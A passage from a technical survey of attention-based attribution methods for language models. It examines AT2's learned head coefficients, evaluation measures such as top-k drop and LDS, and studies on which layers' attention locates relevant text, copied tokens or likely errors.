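| Layer average, with or without the sink | Combine the stored weights | No | No |
| Weights multiplied by vector length | Read the value vectors as well | No | No |
| GlobEnc and ALTI | Split every position's vector by source in each layer | No | No |
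| ALTI-Logit | The same, plus a dot product with the output word | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient-weighted layer average | One backward pass | Yes | No |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | Backward passes for gradients and relevance | Yes | No |
| AttnLRP | One backward pass with special rules | Yes | Yes |
| GLIMPSE | One backward pass per generated token | Yes | No |

Splitting vectors by source is fast on short texts. Modarressi and colleagues needed 5 seconds to compute all their versions for 256 film-review sentences, while a gradient-based measure of every link between positions took about two hours. But the work grows with the square of the text's length. For a 1,000-token prompt in Llama 3 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, the vectors for every pair of positions in one layer would take about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. A corrected layer average avoids this because it needs only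 the vectors that reach the read-out position.

Backward passes need more memory than prediction alone because the software has to keep intermediate results from every layer. Each output the user asks about also needs its own backward pass. Explaining every token of a 50-token answer with GLIMPSE takes 50 backward passes, whereas a layer average can reuse the attention weights computed while generating the answer.

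Starting from a particular output doesn't guarantee that the scores will be specific to it. Chefer and colleagues masked the pixels ranked highest by explanations of either the model's predicted class or the correct class, then measured the remaining accuracy, where lower is better. An older version of LRP scored 41.94% for the predicted class and 41.93% for the correct class, and its maps looked nearly the same whichever class it explained. Their own method scored 17.03% for the predicted class and 16.04% for the correct class, and on images with two objects it highlighted a different object for each class.

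## Learning how much weight each layer and head deserves

The layer average multiplies the attention weights of every head by the same coefficient, $1/(LH)$, which is 1/1,024 in Llama 3 8B. Giving head $h$ of layer $l$ its own coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ turns the average into a weighted sum:

$$s_i = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{lh}\,a_{r,i}^{\,l,h}$$

Some simple methods amount to setting these coefficients by hand. Using only the last layer sets them to zero everywhere else. *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (2025), which uses attention to find the facts a model needs in a long prompt, counts only the last quarter of the layers because they seemed to identify the relevant text best in preliminary experiments. In Llama 3.1 8B, that keeps 256 of the 1,024 heads. Retrieving facts this way raised Llama 3.2 3B's score on a deduction task to 74, from 47 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.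 This comparison tests the retrieval method as a whole, so it provides little evidence about the choice of layers.

Heads within a layer also deserve different weights, and 1,024 coefficients are too many to set by hand. Mylonas and colleagues searched a few hundred fixed combinations for each text. The alternative is to fit the coefficients to data on how the model's output changes when parts of the prompt are removed.

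### How AT2 fits the coefficients

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do this with a method called AT2 (Attribution with Attention). They first divide the prompt into sources, the units that will get scores. A source can be a token, a sentence or a whole passage. For each source $s$ and each head, they add up the attention that the source's tokens receive and average it over the $T$ tokens of the output. The score of the source is the weighted sum of these totals:

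$$A_s^{\,l,h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i \in s} a_{r_t,i}^{\,l,h}, \qquad w_s = \sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,A_s^{\,l,h}$$

Next, they remove random sets of sources and record the probability $p$ that the model still gives to its original output. Each source has a probability of ½ of being in the removed set. They don't delete its tokens from the text but block all attention to them, in every layer and head. If $v_s$ is 1 for a source that stays and 0 for one that goes, AT2's prediction is the sum of the remaining scores:

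$$\hat{f}(v) = \sum_s v_s\,w_s$$

Training starts from equal coefficients, which give the plain average, and adjusts them to maximize the correlation between the predictions and the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Log-odds suit a linear prediction better than probabilities do because they have no upper or lower limit.

Suppose a model has two heads and the prompt has three sentences, A, B and C. Head 1 gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 of its attention, and head 2 gives them 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With a coefficient of 0.5 for each head, the scores are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.15. With coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, they are 0.55, 0.16 and 0.11. If the answer depends mainly on A, four random removals might give these results:

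| Sentences kept | Probability of the answer | Prediction, equal coefficients | Prediction, coefficients 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A and C | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| B and C | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The correlation with the log-odds is 0.77 for equal coefficients and above 0.99 for the unequal ones, so training would shift weight towards head 1.

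AT2 computes the correlation separately for each training example. Doubling all the predictions doesn't change a correlation, so training determines the ratios between a text's scores but not their size. A score of 0.3 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular fall in probability.

One coefficient per head can correct some of the problems with raw attention. It is enough to correct a head's weights when the vectors that the head adds have a similar effect for all tokens. But it cannot match both a sink and an ordinary word, because their vectors differ in effect. It also cannot undo the mixing of tokens, although training can lower the coefficients of late layers.

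### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

To evaluate AT2, its developers used two measures that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, had already applied to prompts. The first is the top-$k$ drop. It removes the $k$ sources with the highest scores and measures how far the log-probability of the original output $Y$ falls:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \ln p(Y \mid \text{full prompt}) - \ln p(Y \mid \text{prompt without the top } k \text{ sources})$$

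If the answer in the example has a probability of 0.85 with the full prompt, the unequal coefficients rank A first and give a top-1 drop of $\ln 0.85 - \ln 0.20 \approx 1.45$. Equal coefficients rank B first, and removing it lowers the log-probability by only 0.13.

The second measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), comes from research that traces a model's behaviour to its training data. It takes many random removals and calculates the rank correlation between the actual probabilities and the summed scores of the sources that remain:

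$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left(\{p(v^{(1)}),\dots,p(v^{(m)})\},\ \{\hat{f}(v^{(1)}),\dots,\hat{f}(v^{(m)})\}\right)$$

In the example, the LDS is 1 for the unequal coefficients and 0.8 for the equal ones. The equal coefficients get a fairly high LDS even though they put the wrong sentence first, because the LDS evaluates all the scores together. The top-$k$ drop evaluates only which sources are at the top.

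Both measures define a source's importance by how much the model needed it to produce the output, whether or not the source supports that output. If a model gives a wrong answer because it misread a sentence, that sentence should get a high score, even though a method that looks for supporting evidence might find none.

### Why the average works on some models and not others

ContextCite, the earlier method, removes random sets of sources and fits a score for every source directly, without using attention. It uses a form of regression that sets most scores to zero, which works with few removals because most outputs depend on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences. But a user has to repeat the removals for every new output.

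Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with the plain average of attention over all heads and layers, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The average came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry found the same contrast in their AT2 experiments on the next versions of these models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They trained the coefficients on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which takes about 64,000 forward passes (runs of the model). They then tested the coefficients on 400 examples from each of four datasets, one of news articles to summarise and three of questions with accompanying documents. They used two further datasets for a third model, a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1. This model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they traced its answers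 back to that reasoning as well as to any passage in the prompt.

Averaged across the datasets, AT2 had a larger top-5 drop and a higher LDS than both the plain average and a gradient method. It performed about as well as fitting scores to each output separately using many removals. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did badly. So that model's attention weights contain the information needed for a good explanation, but averaging them with equal coefficients obscures it.

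In one example, Phi-3.5-mini processed a report of an American football game and generated a statement that a kicker had made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. Head 4 in layer 19 attended strongly to these three distances in the report, while head 22 in layer 6 and head 10 in layer 25 attended to words that seem unrelated. The plain average was highest for an apparently arbitrary token, whereas AT2's scores resembled those from 256 removals.

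Anyone who uses the average can't tell from the attention weights alone which kind of model they come from, but can find out with a few dozen removals on sample texts. If the average has a low LDS on those texts, its explanations of other outputs are probably poor too.

### Which layers get large coefficients

In Phi-3.5-mini, the coefficients furthest from zero were concentrated in the middle layers, but in Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek distillation they were spread more evenly over the network. This may explain why the average works better on Llama, since averaging dilutes a signal that only some layers carry, but three models are too few to confirm it. The spread in Llama 3.1 8B also gives no reason to use only the last quarter of its layers, as the fact-retrieval method does.

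A head with a large coefficient doesn't necessarily have a large influence on the scores. A head that gives most of its attention to a sink has little left for the other tokens, so it needs a larger coefficient to affect their scores as much as other heads do. Comparing layers fairly would require multiplying each coefficient by the typical attention it applies to.

The coefficients also measure prediction rather than causation. A head whose attention follows the important words can get a large coefficient even if its own output changes nothing. Researchers have to remove heads instead of text to find out which ones the output depends on. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this by switching off a random 75% of a model's heads, 10,000 times for each sample, and fitting a linear model that predicts the output's logit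 from which heads remain. Those coefficients show how much the output depends on each head, but not whether the head's attention weights point to the right words, which someone combining the weights needs to know.

### Do the coefficients transfer?

AT2 would be of little use if every kind of text needed its own coefficients, so Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry also trained a version on general data. For the two models without written reasoning, they used Dolly 15k, a collection of instructions with accompanying texts. For the DeepSeek distillation, they used AGIEval, a set of reasoning problems in law, logic and other subjects. The general coefficients performed about as well as those trained on the task. Both sets were trained with single tokens as sources, but they also worked well for whole sentences.

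A test by another group gave less favourable results. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) traced statements in conversations between users and AI agents back to the earlier messages and tool results behind them. They compared the plain average with the published AT2 coefficients for four models. In the direct version, they scored all earlier turns once. In the stepwise version, they repeated the scoring for any top-scoring turn the assistant had written, until they reached an outside source.

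The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the links between turns. In each cell, the plain average comes first and AT2 second. ConFETTI and TauBench are collections of conversations, and TauBench's conversations are longer.

| Model | ConFETTI, direct | ConFETTI, stepwise | TauBench, direct | TauBench, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 / 39.6 | 72.1 / 71.2 | 20.3 / 17.0 | 52.5 / 40.3 |
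| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 / 40.7 | 73.0 / 73.4 | 20.6 / 19.1 | 55.0 / 62.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 38.9 / 40.7 | 70.5 / 73.4 | 18.7 / 18.0 | 52.3 / 61.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation (7B) | 35.6 / 39.7 | 65.7 / 71.4 | 15.6 / 18.2 | 50.0 / 53.4 |

When applied once, the two methods were within about four points of each other, and AT2 was ahead in five of the eight comparisons. The differences were larger in the stepwise version. On TauBench, AT2 gained up to nine points on three models but lost 12 on Llama 3.1 8B, where the plain average had already done well in the removal tests.

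These scores measure something different from the top-$k$ drop and the LDS. Language models produced the reference links, with some human checks, so the links show where a piece of information came from, not what influenced the model under study. GPT-4.1 also wrote the assistant's side of the TauBench conversations, so the four models were reading text they had not produced. The results are consistent with AT2's advantage at predicting the effect of removals, but they show that this advantage need not carry over to a different purpose, or to texts full of tool calls, which are unlike the training data.

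The stepwise procedure helped much more than the coefficients did, adding 23 to 44 points. If an assistant looks up a booking, summarises it and later answers from the summary, the answer may barely attend to the booking itself. No choice of coefficients can recover a source that received almost no attention. Tang and colleagues solve this by explaining the summary as well, much as attention rollout traces a position's content back through earlier layers.

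### Speed and context pruning

Once the coefficients are learned, AT2 takes little more time than averaging. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took less than half as long as one forward pass and less than an eighth as long as one backward pass, including the time to recompute the attention weights. Tang and colleagues timed both AT2 and the plain average at about 0.2 seconds per statement on ConFETTI. ContextCite with 64 removals took 9.5 seconds per statement on ConFETTI and 25.5 seconds on TauBench.

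This speed makes it practical to use attributions while a model is answering. Each HotpotQA question requires combining information from two passages, which are mixed with irrelevant ones. Models answer much better when they see only the two relevant passages. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry had a model answer from the full set, kept only the passages with the highest scores, and had it answer again. Across 4,000 questions, pruning with AT2 improved the answers more than pruning with the plain average or with 32 removals per question. The AT2 coefficients came from HotpotQA's training questions, so this experiment doesn't test transfer. It does provide evidence beyond the removal measures, because it measured whether the answers were correct.

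### Learning from human highlights

Coefficients can also come from people's judgements about which words matter. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trains a small network called ExpNet to reproduce such judgements from BERT's attention. Its input for each token is 24 numbers from the last layer, which are the attention from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads. The network has 16 hidden units and 417 parameters in total, and it outputs the probability that the token is important. Unlike AT2, it can combine heads in non-linear ways, but it doesn't use the other 11 layers.

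Mihaila used three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). Human annotators had highlighted the important words in HateXplain. For the other two tasks, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet highlighted the training texts and people highlighted the test texts. Mihaila trained each version of ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on the third. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the test highlights.

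| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer attention, averaged over heads | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet scored highest on all three tasks, but the comparison favours it. The other methods had to mark a fixed number of tokens per text, whereas ExpNet marked every token above a threshold. On SST-2, its precision of 0.285 and recall of 0.660 imply that it marked 2.3 times as many tokens as the annotators did. The fixed number for CoLA was 15, which is more tokens than many of the sentences contain. The other methods therefore marked nearly every token, and found almost all the right ones but with a precision of only about 0.21. The published score for random marking is higher than chance could produce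 at that precision, so the CoLA scores are unreliable. When the methods were compared only on how they ranked the tokens, ExpNet was best on SST-2, but some gradient methods did slightly better on the other two tasks.

The experiments with partial inputs show that highlights can agree with people's without being faithful to the model. On HateXplain, a version of ExpNet that used only the attention from each token to [CLS] scored 0.503, better than the full network. Those weights clearly help to predict what people highlight, and they may reflect something that happened in earlier layers. But in BERT's last layer, they cannot affect the classification, which depends only on the final vector at [CLS]. ExpNet is useful for producing highlights that people would choose, but its results provide little evidence about which heads or layers the model relied on.

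### What learned coefficients cost

Training AT2 takes 64,000 passes, about as many as ContextCite uses to explain 2,000 outputs at 32 removals each. That is little compute for a monitoring system that explains thousands of outputs a day. For someone with a few dozen outputs to examine, removing sources directly takes less compute and doesn't require assuming that attention is informative.

The coefficients have to be trained separately for each model, because head 4 in layer 19 does something different in another model. AT2's page on PyPI, the main index of Python software, offers ready-made coefficients for a few popular models and scripts for training coefficients for others. Tang and colleagues could test only the four models whose coefficients were public. In a hybrid such as Qwen3.5-0.8B, AT2 would have to predict the effect of removals using only the full-attention layers, and nobody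 knows how well that would work.

Learned coefficients also depend on the assumptions in their training data. ExpNet reproduces the annotators' habits. AT2 learns from only one kind of removal, in which about half of the sources are missing, so its coefficients reflect what matters on average under that condition. A user usually wants to know what mattered when all the sources were present.

The linear prediction also fails to distinguish sentences that duplicate each other from sentences that are needed together. Suppose two sentences each state the answer, so the model needs only one of them. With random removal, the first makes a difference only when the second is missing, which happens half the time, so each gets half the credit. If the answer instead requires both sentences, the first makes a difference only when the second is present, which also happens half the time, so each again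 gets half the credit. ContextCite would give the same scores in both cases, and AT2 learns to imitate such scores. Removing one sentence at a time distinguishes the two cases, because the model loses the answer only when it needs both sentences.

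## Which layers' attention carries the relevant signal

The attention weights in a decoder's middle layers are not necessarily the most useful, even though those layers usually give the best text embeddings. A vector can contain a fact that no head is using at that point, while attention weights show where a position is collecting information. AT2's largest coefficients were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the whole depth of Llama 3.1 8B. Other studies have measured how well each layer's attention picks out relevant text, and their results depend on the task, the model and how they turn the weights into a score.

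### Finding relevant text

Question-answering systems often retrieve far more text than they need. In *AttnComp*, Luo, Cao and Luo (2025) use attention to cut it down. To find suitable heads, they used long articles with questions and marked supporting sentences, and measured how much attention each head gave from the question's tokens to those sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, certain heads in the middle layers gave the supporting sentences noticeably more attention than heads in the lower and upper layers did.

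They then chose 16 of the 32 heads in layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, at 44% depth. They gave the model an instruction, 100 retrieved passages of about 100 words each and a question, and kept the passages that received the most attention, stopping when the total attention on those passages and the instruction reached a threshold. With about six passages chosen this way, the model answered 42.3% of questions correctly, the same as with all 100. With no passages, it answered 24.3% correctly.

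Luo and colleagues also tried other depths, both before and after training the attention layer on 8,000 examples. The passage counts below are estimates from the published compression rates.

| Layer (relative depth) | Passages kept, untrained | Accuracy, untrained (%) | Passages kept, trained | Accuracy, trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (25%) | 3 | 12.4 | 13 | 41.8 |
| 14 (44%) | 16 | 44.2 | 6 | 44.2 |
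| 16 (50%) | 5 | 40.9 | 7 | 43.7 |
| 24 (75%) | 0.5 | 26.2 | 13 | 43.5 |
| 32 (100%) | 0.5 | 26.1 | 17 | 41.8 |

Without training, the two middle layers did far better than the others, but the rows are not directly comparable because the layers kept different amounts of text. Layer 8 kept about three passages and the model did worse than with none, so its attention evidently selected misleading text. Layers 24 and 32 kept almost nothing, which explains why their accuracy is close to the model's accuracy with no passages. A likely cause of this is an attention sink. The instruction contains the first token, so a layer that gives this token most of its attention can reach the threshold before the method adds any passages. These late layers may still rank the passages well with their remaining attention.

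The trained results are all within 2.4 points of each other, and the training changed only about 0.5% of the parameters. The vectors at every depth therefore contain enough information to find the relevant passages. The model's own attention weights, however, point to those passages mainly in the middle layers.

In *Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models*, Gupta, You and colleagues (2025) studied a related task, training Mistral 7B to read a question and a list of documents and write the number of the most relevant one. They measured attention from the end of the prompt to the relevant document at every layer of the trained model. It was weak in the initial layers, strengthened between about layers 8 and 24 of 32 (25–75% depth), and then held steady or faded slightly. Layers 12 to 24 became the best at ranking the right document first. They used layer 20, at 63% depth, and report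 that any reasonable middle layer works about as well.

The signal also depended on token position. It was clearest at tokens near the end of the prompt, such as the colon just before the answer, and averaging over the whole question would dilute it. With 50 documents to choose from, attention ranked the right one first for 27.6% of questions, compared with 28.7% when the model wrote out its answer. Attention came this close to the model's output only after the model was trained on the same task.

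### Questions that need several steps

Some questions can't be answered from one passage. To find the population of Chicago at the time of the Great Fire, a reader first needs the date of the fire, then the population in that year. In *AttentionRetriever*, Fu, Do and colleagues (2026) used questions like this, which can be split into smaller ones, and recorded how highly each layer ranked the paragraph that answers each part. They tested Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B.

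Only some layers were accurate, and most of these were in the second half of the network. Earlier layers tended to attend more to the paragraph for the part of the question that can be answered on its own, and later layers to the paragraphs for the parts that depend on it. In the Chicago example, the model would attend to the date first and to the population figure some layers later, so no single layer would show all the evidence.

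Fu and colleagues therefore combine several layers, but by taking a maximum instead of an average. The score of a sentence $s$ is

$$a_s = \max_{l,\;t,\;i \in s}\; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{t,i}^{\,l,h}$$

where $l$ runs over the layers that were best for at least one part of the questions, $t$ over the tokens of the question and $i$ over the tokens of the sentence. Suppose one of 28 layers gives a token a weight of 0.14 and the others give it nothing, while a token in another sentence gets 0.01 in every layer. The average over layers is 0.005 for the first token and 0.01 for the second, so it ranks them in the wrong order if the brief peak is the real evidence. The maximum ranks them correctly. But it would also pick up a peak in a layer that attends to something irrelevant, which is why the choice of layers matters more for a maximum than for an average.

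With these scores, ordinary text embeddings and a search for related names, Llama 3.2 3B reached an average F1 of 0.547 on six collections of long documents, compared with 0.409 for the best existing retrieval model. F1 fell to 0.448 without attention, but only to 0.528 without embeddings for scoring sentences. Fu and colleagues did not compare their chosen layers with all layers, so the result is stronger evidence for using attention in search than for their choice of layers.

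All three studies include a version of Mistral 7B, so differences between models can't fully explain why they locate the signal at different depths.

| Study | Where the attention comes from | What counts as the score | Most useful layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | All tokens of the question | Total attention to the evidence, for each head | Certain heads in the middle layers |
| Gupta and colleagues | Tokens near the end of the prompt | Total attention to each document | 38–75% depth |
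| Fu and colleagues | The question token that gives the largest weight | Largest weight on any token of the paragraph | Mostly above 50% depth |

The ranges overlap between about 50% and 75%, and "middle" is vague enough to cover most of the remaining difference. The amount of attention that goes to a sink also affects an attention total, but not a ranking of paragraphs within one layer.

The evidence shows up in the middle layers even though most heads there attend mainly to a sink. This can happen if a few heads locate it and the rest add little to the layer's average attention outside the sink.

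### Copying from the context

When a model copies a word from its prompt, the heads involved in copying should attend to that word in the prompt. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) used this to identify retrieval heads, a small set of heads in each model that often attend to the word the model is about to copy. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined these heads one generated token at a time. They hid a sentence containing a random string in a long text and asked the model to repeat the string. They counted a head as active at a given step if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model wrote next.

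In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at each step, and 238 were active at least once. The set changed quickly, and only about 28% of the heads active at either of two consecutive steps were active at both. When Lin and colleagues switched off the active heads at each step, the model almost always failed. Switching off the same number of heads from a fixed ranking, based on how often heads copy overall, did much less damage.

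Lin and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of heads, even a fairly large one, fails to cover most of the active ones. Their own figures suggest otherwise. They measure overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. For the top 100 heads of the fixed ranking, it was 0.124. With only 13 heads active, it could hardly have been higher than 0.13, even if every active head had been in the top 100. If $D$ is the set of active heads and $S$ the fixed set,

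$$|D \cap S| = J\,|D \cup S| \;\geq\; J\,|S| = 0.124 \times 100 \approx 12.4$$

So on average at least 12 of the 13 active heads belonged to the top 100. For the top 20, where the similarity was 0.351, the same calculation gives a minimum of only seven. About a tenth of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B therefore did nearly all of the copying, although the active heads changed from token to token. Someone who wants to explain copied words could keep the top 100 and use the attention weights to see which heads are active.

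Lin and colleagues also compared ways of selecting just five heads. On questions that require combining several facts, they gave the model only the parts of the context that the selected heads attended to. The table shows F1 scores for the answers. For the first column, a small trained network predicted the best heads at each step.

| Model | Heads chosen at each step | Fixed heads | Random heads | No context |
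|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.559 | 0.510 | 0.367 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.499 | 0.539 | 0.314 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.358 | 0.343 | 0.280 | 0.296 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.384 | 0.379 | 0.376 | 0.275 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.269 | 0.251 | 0.109 | 0.233 |

Choosing heads by their behaviour was much better than choosing at random in four of the five models. Updating the choice at every step helped much less, and made the results worse for Llama 3.2 3B. The experiment did not include an average over all heads, so it doesn't show whether choosing heads is better than using the plain average, or by how much.

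There is some evidence from an older model about where such heads are in the network. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the layers of LLaMA-1 7B one at a time while the model looked up values in a list of key–value pairs. Removing one of the first two layers lowered accuracy by up to 60 percentage points, and removing layer 8 or layer 10, at roughly 30% depth, also lowered it noticeably. They then removed single heads from layers 8 and 10. In layer 8, removing any one of several heads lowered accuracy by up to five points. The pattern in layer 10 was similar but weaker.

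### Judging whether an answer is correct

Attention can also help to predict whether a model's answer is right. This is a different use from token attribution, since it yields one score for the whole answer, but it allows a comparison between using all heads and selecting some. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measure how widely a head spreads its attention from position $t$:

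$$1 - \sum_j \left(a_{t,j}\right)^2$$

A head that gives one token 0.9 of its attention and another 0.1 scores 0.18, while a head that gives four tokens 0.25 each scores 0.75. They argue that further training would change widely spread attention more easily, so an answer that relies on it is less likely to have a firm basis in the training data.

The study averaged this quantity over positions and over every head in every layer, for five models and five sets of questions. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). The plain average reached 0.736. An earlier attention score, which uses a single layer at 80% depth, reached 0.685, but it also uses the attention weights to calculate a different quantity, so the depth may not be the reason for its lower result.

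Ostmeier and colleagues then trained a classifier to weight the heads, with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to zero. It scored 0.141 higher than the plain average on new questions from the dataset it was trained on, but only 0.001 higher on other datasets. They report that the middle layers carry most of the signal, but the poor transfer between datasets is a reason to be cautious about selecting layers or heads from a handful of examples.

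Their score cannot distinguish a head that focuses on evidence from one that attends mostly to a sink, because attention is concentrated in both. The attention weight on a sink can also be informative. In layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, Luo and colleagues found that attention to the first token rose substantially when they replaced the retrieved passages with random ones. Removing the sink therefore discards a sign that the prompt may contain nothing relevant.

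Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, compared three ways of combining heads more directly. They wanted to detect hallucinations, answers that are false or that contradict the prompt. Their method, adapted from earlier work, tracks the model's confidence from one generated token to the next. At layer $l$, the confidence after token $t$ is

$$c_t^{\,l} = \alpha\,p_t + (1-\alpha)\,a_t^{\,l}\,c_{t-1}^{\,l}$$

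where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token, $a_t^{\,l}$ is its attention to the preceding token, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attention can come from one selected head per layer, from the mean over heads, or from attention rollout up to that layer. The method then uses the layer with the greatest uncertainty.

| Test (AUROC) | Selected head | Mean over heads | Rollout |
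|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets, average of six models | 0.789 | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| Passages that contradict themselves, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.709 | 0.696 | 0.685 |

Over all datasets, the three versions differed by less than 0.01 in every model. The selected head did slightly better on self-contradictory passages, but this result covers only one model and one dataset. The three versions perform similarly partly because they all use the same token probabilities. A score based on those probabilities alone averaged 0.752.

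Hajji and colleagues also tried replacing attention to the preceding token with the average attention to all input tokens. The weights in a row sum to 1, so for a 200-token input this average is at most 0.005 and the attention term is nearly zero. This version's good results therefore can't depend much on what the model attended to.

### Grammar and images

The idea that attention is most informative in the middle layers predates these studies. In 2019, Vig and Belinkov's *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* compared GPT-2's attention weights with the grammatical links between words, such as the link between a verb and its subject. The two matched best in the middle layers.

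For images, researchers have left out the early layers more often than the late ones, as in SkipPLUS and in Shen's test of gradient-weighted attention from the last 12 layers.

### Attending to the evidence and causing the answer

A head can attend to the right text without affecting what the model writes. For example, Gupta and colleagues trained one version of their model only to direct its attention at layer 20 to the right document, not to write the answer. Its attention ranked the right document first for 28.6% of questions, but its written answer was correct for only 15.8%. For a version trained to do both, the figures were 29.1% and 28.7%. The first version's attention weights would have explained many of its answers poorly.

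Conversely, a layer can be essential even if its attention doesn't point to the evidence. When Song and colleagues repeated their key–value test on Llama 3.1 8B, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points. Removing any later layer made almost no difference, even though Luo and colleagues found evidence-seeking heads at layer 14 of the same model.

The early layers probably matter because every later layer depends on their output. In Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, the first layer's feed-forward block also creates the massive activation that the attention sinks rely on. Song and colleagues removed whole layers, including their feed-forward blocks, so a large drop in accuracy doesn't mean that the removed layer's attention was retrieving anything.

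The later layers may look dispensable because they can compensate for one another. In Llama 3.1 8B, 238 heads copied text at some point, and since each layer has only 32 heads, they must span at least eight layers. Removing one layer leaves most of them working. When Lin and colleagues switched off all the active heads at once, regardless of layer, copying failed. The two experiments used different tasks, but together they suggest that retrieval in this model is spread over many layers and that removing one layer at a time underestimates their contribution.

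The scoring method also affects which layers seem important. On MMLU, Song and colleagues found that only the earliest layers seemed important when they compared the probabilities of the answer options. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and late layers also reduced performance substantially. Their key–value test used probabilities, so it may have missed some of the later layers' contribution.

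On school maths problems with written reasoning, removing any one of several layers of Qwen3 8B sharply lowered accuracy. The largest drops, of as much as 50 points or more, came from removing layers 6, 23 and 35 (of 36, numbered from 0). Removing certain single heads in layer 35, the last layer, lowered accuracy by about 60 points. The output of a head in the last layer goes straight into the prediction of the next token, and no later layer can use it. Such a head could therefore be vital for writing the solution in the right form without having found the relevant numbers. Llama 3.1 8B depended mostly on its early and middle layers for the same problems.

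### Why there is no single best layer

Some of the variation comes from the models, which differ in the layer at which sinks form and in the spread of retrieval heads. Relative depth makes models easier to compare, but it still leaves a wide range of candidate layers. Luo and colleagues chose layer 14 of 32, which corresponds to layer 35 in the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, while Gupta and colleagues chose layer 20 of 32, which corresponds to layer 50. None of the three studies on finding text included a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so there is no direct evidence for using either layer 35 or layer 50 in the 70B model.

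The most useful layer also depends on the output being explained, and may change within a single answer. A model can use different layers for each step of a two-step question, and the heads that copy one word may be inactive for the next.

The simple noise model used earlier to assess averaging shows how much is at stake. For an average over $m$ layers, $k$ of them informative, with a noise correlation of $\rho$ between layers, the signal-to-noise ratio is

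$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{m\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)}}\cdot\frac{s}{\sigma}$$

If layers 12 to 24 of 32 are the informative ones, as in the ranking study, $k$ is 13 for an average over all layers. The table gives the ratio in units of $s/\sigma$, the ratio for a single informative layer.

| Layers averaged | Informative layers among them | Independent noise | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 only | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
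| All 32 | 13 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 12 to 24 | 13 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 to 15 | 4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Averaging exactly the informative layers would be much better than averaging all layers, by a factor of about two if the noise is slightly correlated. A band of the same width that starts nine layers too early would be worse than the full average and, with correlated noise, worse than layer 20 alone. These ratios assume that the informative layers are equally good and the others contain no signal, which won't be exactly true of real models. The three text-finding studies did not compare averaging the middle layers with averaging all layers, so the size of the real gain is unknown.

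## How attention explanations are tested and what the tests can show

Experiments can test whether averaging attention over all layers explains a model's decisions better than using a selected band of layers, but the result depends on how the experimenter scores an explanation. Researchers have argued about scoring since 2019, when three papers tested attention weights on models much simpler than today's transformers.

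### The 2019 dispute

According to *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), attention weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. The paper's main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text in both directions, followed by one attention layer. That layer averages the LSTM's vectors using a single set of weights and passes the result to a classifier.

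To test the first condition, they used Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

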